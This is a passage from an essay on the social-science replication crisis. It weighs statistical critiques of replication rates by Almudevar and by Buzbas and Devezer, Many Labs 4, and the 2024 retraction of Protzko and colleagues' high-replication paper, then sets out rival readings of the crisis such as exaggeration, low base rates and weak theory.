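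The calculation also counts some false findings twice. The 47% is an average over all the original findings, including those whose corrected effect is zero and whose replications would fail 95% of the time. The formula should use the average for true effects only, because it already allows for false findings through the base rate. Removing the double counting would raise the predicted rate and make the fit worse. Assuming less power in the original studies would lower the predicted rate again. The model has enough adjustable numbers to reproduce the 36%, so matching that figure doesn't show that the original research was sound.

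The 2015 team wrote that about 89 replications should succeed "if all original effects were true and accurately estimated". Almudevar and Almudevar treat this as an assumption that every hypothesis was true. The statement reads more naturally as a benchmark, though a misleading one, because no field that tests uncertain hypotheses should expect to reach it.

### Can replication rates establish a crisis?

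Buzbas and Devezer go further and conclude that the methods people used to declare a replication crisis cannot establish that one exists. Part of their argument rests on the variance floor for non-exact replications described earlier. When every replication in a series fills in the details of an experiment in the same way, which they call the benchmark model, the variance of the estimated average success rate never falls below μ(1 − μ)ρ, where μ is the true average rate and ρ measures how much the rate varies among the possible ways of filling in the details. If μ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, this floor is 0.025, a standard deviation of 0.158. The estimate then has a margin of error of about ±0.31 however many replications researchers run, so a result with an average rate of 50% could appear to replicate 20% or 80% of the time.

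Another way to express this is the number of exact replications that would be as informative as m non-exact ones:

effective number = m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With ρ at 0.1, the 100 replications of the 2015 project would be worth only nine exact ones, and SCORE's 274 would be worth ten. These figures look devastating, but they apply to SCORE only if all 274 replications depended on a single choice of details. In reality hundreds of researchers made their own choices for different claims.In the operational model, which is closer to real projects, each laboratory fills in the details for itself and reports one verdict. The variance is then simply

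μ(1 − μ)/m.

The formula no longer includes the variation between laboratories. For SCORE's 55% success rate and 274 claims, it gives a margin of error of about ±6 percentage points, almost exactly what the team reported. So in the more realistic model, researchers can estimate the average rate well and easily distinguish a field with an average of 80% from one with 20%.

They still cannot estimate ρ from single verdicts. Running each design twice would help, since its two results agree with probability

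1 − 2μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ).

When μ is 0.5, the results agree 50% of the time if all designs have the same rate, 65% of the time if ρ is 0.3, and 100% of the time if each design either always works or never does. Researchers could also compare effect sizes instead of classifying each study as a success or failure.

Buzbas and Devezer do this for Many Labs 4, a project that tested whether thinking about death makes Americans more favourable to a writer who praises their country. The original comparison, published in 1994, involved only 23 students and found a very large effect of about 1.3 standard deviations. In the replication, 17 laboratories tested 1,578 people. Some laboratories designed their own version of the study, and others followed advice from the original researchers. Only one found a significant effect in the predicted direction. Buzbas and Devezer count any positive estimate as a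 success and calculate from the spread of the 17 estimates that ρ is about 0.37. They conclude that the series provides almost no information about the true replication rate.

That estimate of ρ is probably too high. The 17 estimates had a standard deviation of 0.25, but with about 93 people per laboratory, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.21. Roughly 70% of the variance could therefore be noise, which Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge they ignored. Allowing for this noise would reduce ρ to about 0.2, and the data do not clearly rule out a ρ of zero. The average effect was only 0.055 standard deviations, so the project is quite informative about the size of the effect, even if the number of positive estimates is not.

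Their other objection is that a field's average replication rate cannot be interpreted, however precisely it is estimated, because a figure such as 36% mixes results from different topics, with different effect sizes and different chances of success. This goes too far, since an unemployment rate also averages over very different people and is still useful. SCORE's rate similarly estimates how often a positive claim from these journals, of a kind that researchers have the resources to repeat, will hold up when a competent team repeats it. A reader who expected 90% would learn something from seeing that the rate is 55%.

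Buzbas and Devezer are right, however, that the rate doesn't show whether the field is healthy. They point out that a 36% rate could come from a field with many small true effects or from one full of false positives. The bold and cautious fields illustrate the same problem. A low rate can show that published claims are less repeatable than people believed, which is one reasonable meaning of "replication crisis", but it doesn't show that most of them are false.

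### A high replication rate and a retraction

A high replication rate can be just as hard to interpret. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had looked for new effects in social and behavioural science and then replicated 16 of one another's discoveries. The laboratories used large samples, registered their studies in advance and documented their procedures thoroughly. The replications were significant in the expected direction 86% of the time. When one laboratory repeated another's study, the effect was on average 97% as large as the original. Protzko and colleagues presented this as evidence that rigorous methods make new findings replicable.

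*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after criticism from Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer. The retraction notice said the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind the main claim, although the paper said they had, and had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. It also said the paper misstated what the project was designed to test. The project had begun as a study of whether effects shrink when scientists keep repeating the experiments. The researchers agreed to the retraction because of the incorrect statement about preregistration, but disputed the other concerns.

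The retraction does not show that the 16 effects were false, since large replications had found most of them again. The more important dispute is about what caused the high replication rate. The study had no comparison group of laboratories using ordinary methods. The laboratories also chose which effects to pursue after pilot studies, and may have chosen ones likely to succeed. By the formula above, a field with a base rate of 50%, 90% power and honest tests would be expected to replicate 86% of its findings. Large samples and sensible hypotheses would be enough to produce that rate, even without preregistration.

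Large samples are one of the practices the paper recommended, so its advice may still be good. But an 86% replication rate does not show that the laboratories explained their effects correctly. A field could reach that rate by studying effects that are easy to produce and of little theoretical interest.

### Rival readings of the crisis

Ioannidis's 2005 prediction that most published findings are false looks too strong for the social sciences as a whole, although the most familiar reading of the replication projects is that they confirmed it. In the reanalysis of SCORE, the average probability that an effect was zero was 28%, and the 2018 project estimated that two thirds of its findings were true. Still, according to *Can a Good Theory Be Built Using Bad Ingredients?*, later research seems largely to have borne out Ioannidis's concerns, and anyone who builds a theory on published effects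 risks relying on unreliable ones. That risk is real even if most findings are true.

An effect can be real and still be too small to support the claim a paper made about it. If Meehl is right that almost everything in psychology correlates with everything else, many of the correlations of 0.1 that survive replication may provide little evidence for the theories that predicted them. The literature may be better described as exaggerated than as false. Exaggeration would be a smaller problem than falsehood for someone who wants to know whether an effect exists, but not for a government deciding whether a policy is worth its cost.

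On Bird's reading, a low replication rate is the normal result of testing hypotheses that are unlikely to be true, and the mistake is to believe a finding before anyone has replicated it. The SCORE team partly agree. They write that the best replication rate is unknown, since researchers who take risks will follow many false leads, and that "the problem to solve is not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence". Ilka Gleibs, a behavioural scientist who worked on the project, takes an optimistic view. *Reproducibility isn't everything* (Hochstrasser, 2026) reports that she regards uncertainty as a normal feature of scientific knowledge rather than a defect. This attitude is reasonable for early research, but harder to defend when papers present single studies as established facts, or when doctors and governments act on them.

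The remaining explanation is weak theory. Buzbas and Devezer suggest that ρ partly measures how much a theory leaves open, because a precise theory would specify which details of an experiment matter. The SCORE team imagine an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as its example of a political leader. A replication today could use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. These are different experiments, and we can tell which of them tests the same claim only if we have a theory of why the original effect occurred.

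Weak theory could also explain the low base rates, since researchers without a good theory have to guess. It could explain why some SCORE results were reversed, if the effects depend on circumstances nobody had identified. But weak theory can't be the whole explanation, because a study with too few participants will exaggerate its effect however good the theory behind it is. The readings also imply different remedies. Larger samples and full publication would do most to reduce false and exaggerated findings, but replicators would still need better theory to know which president to use.
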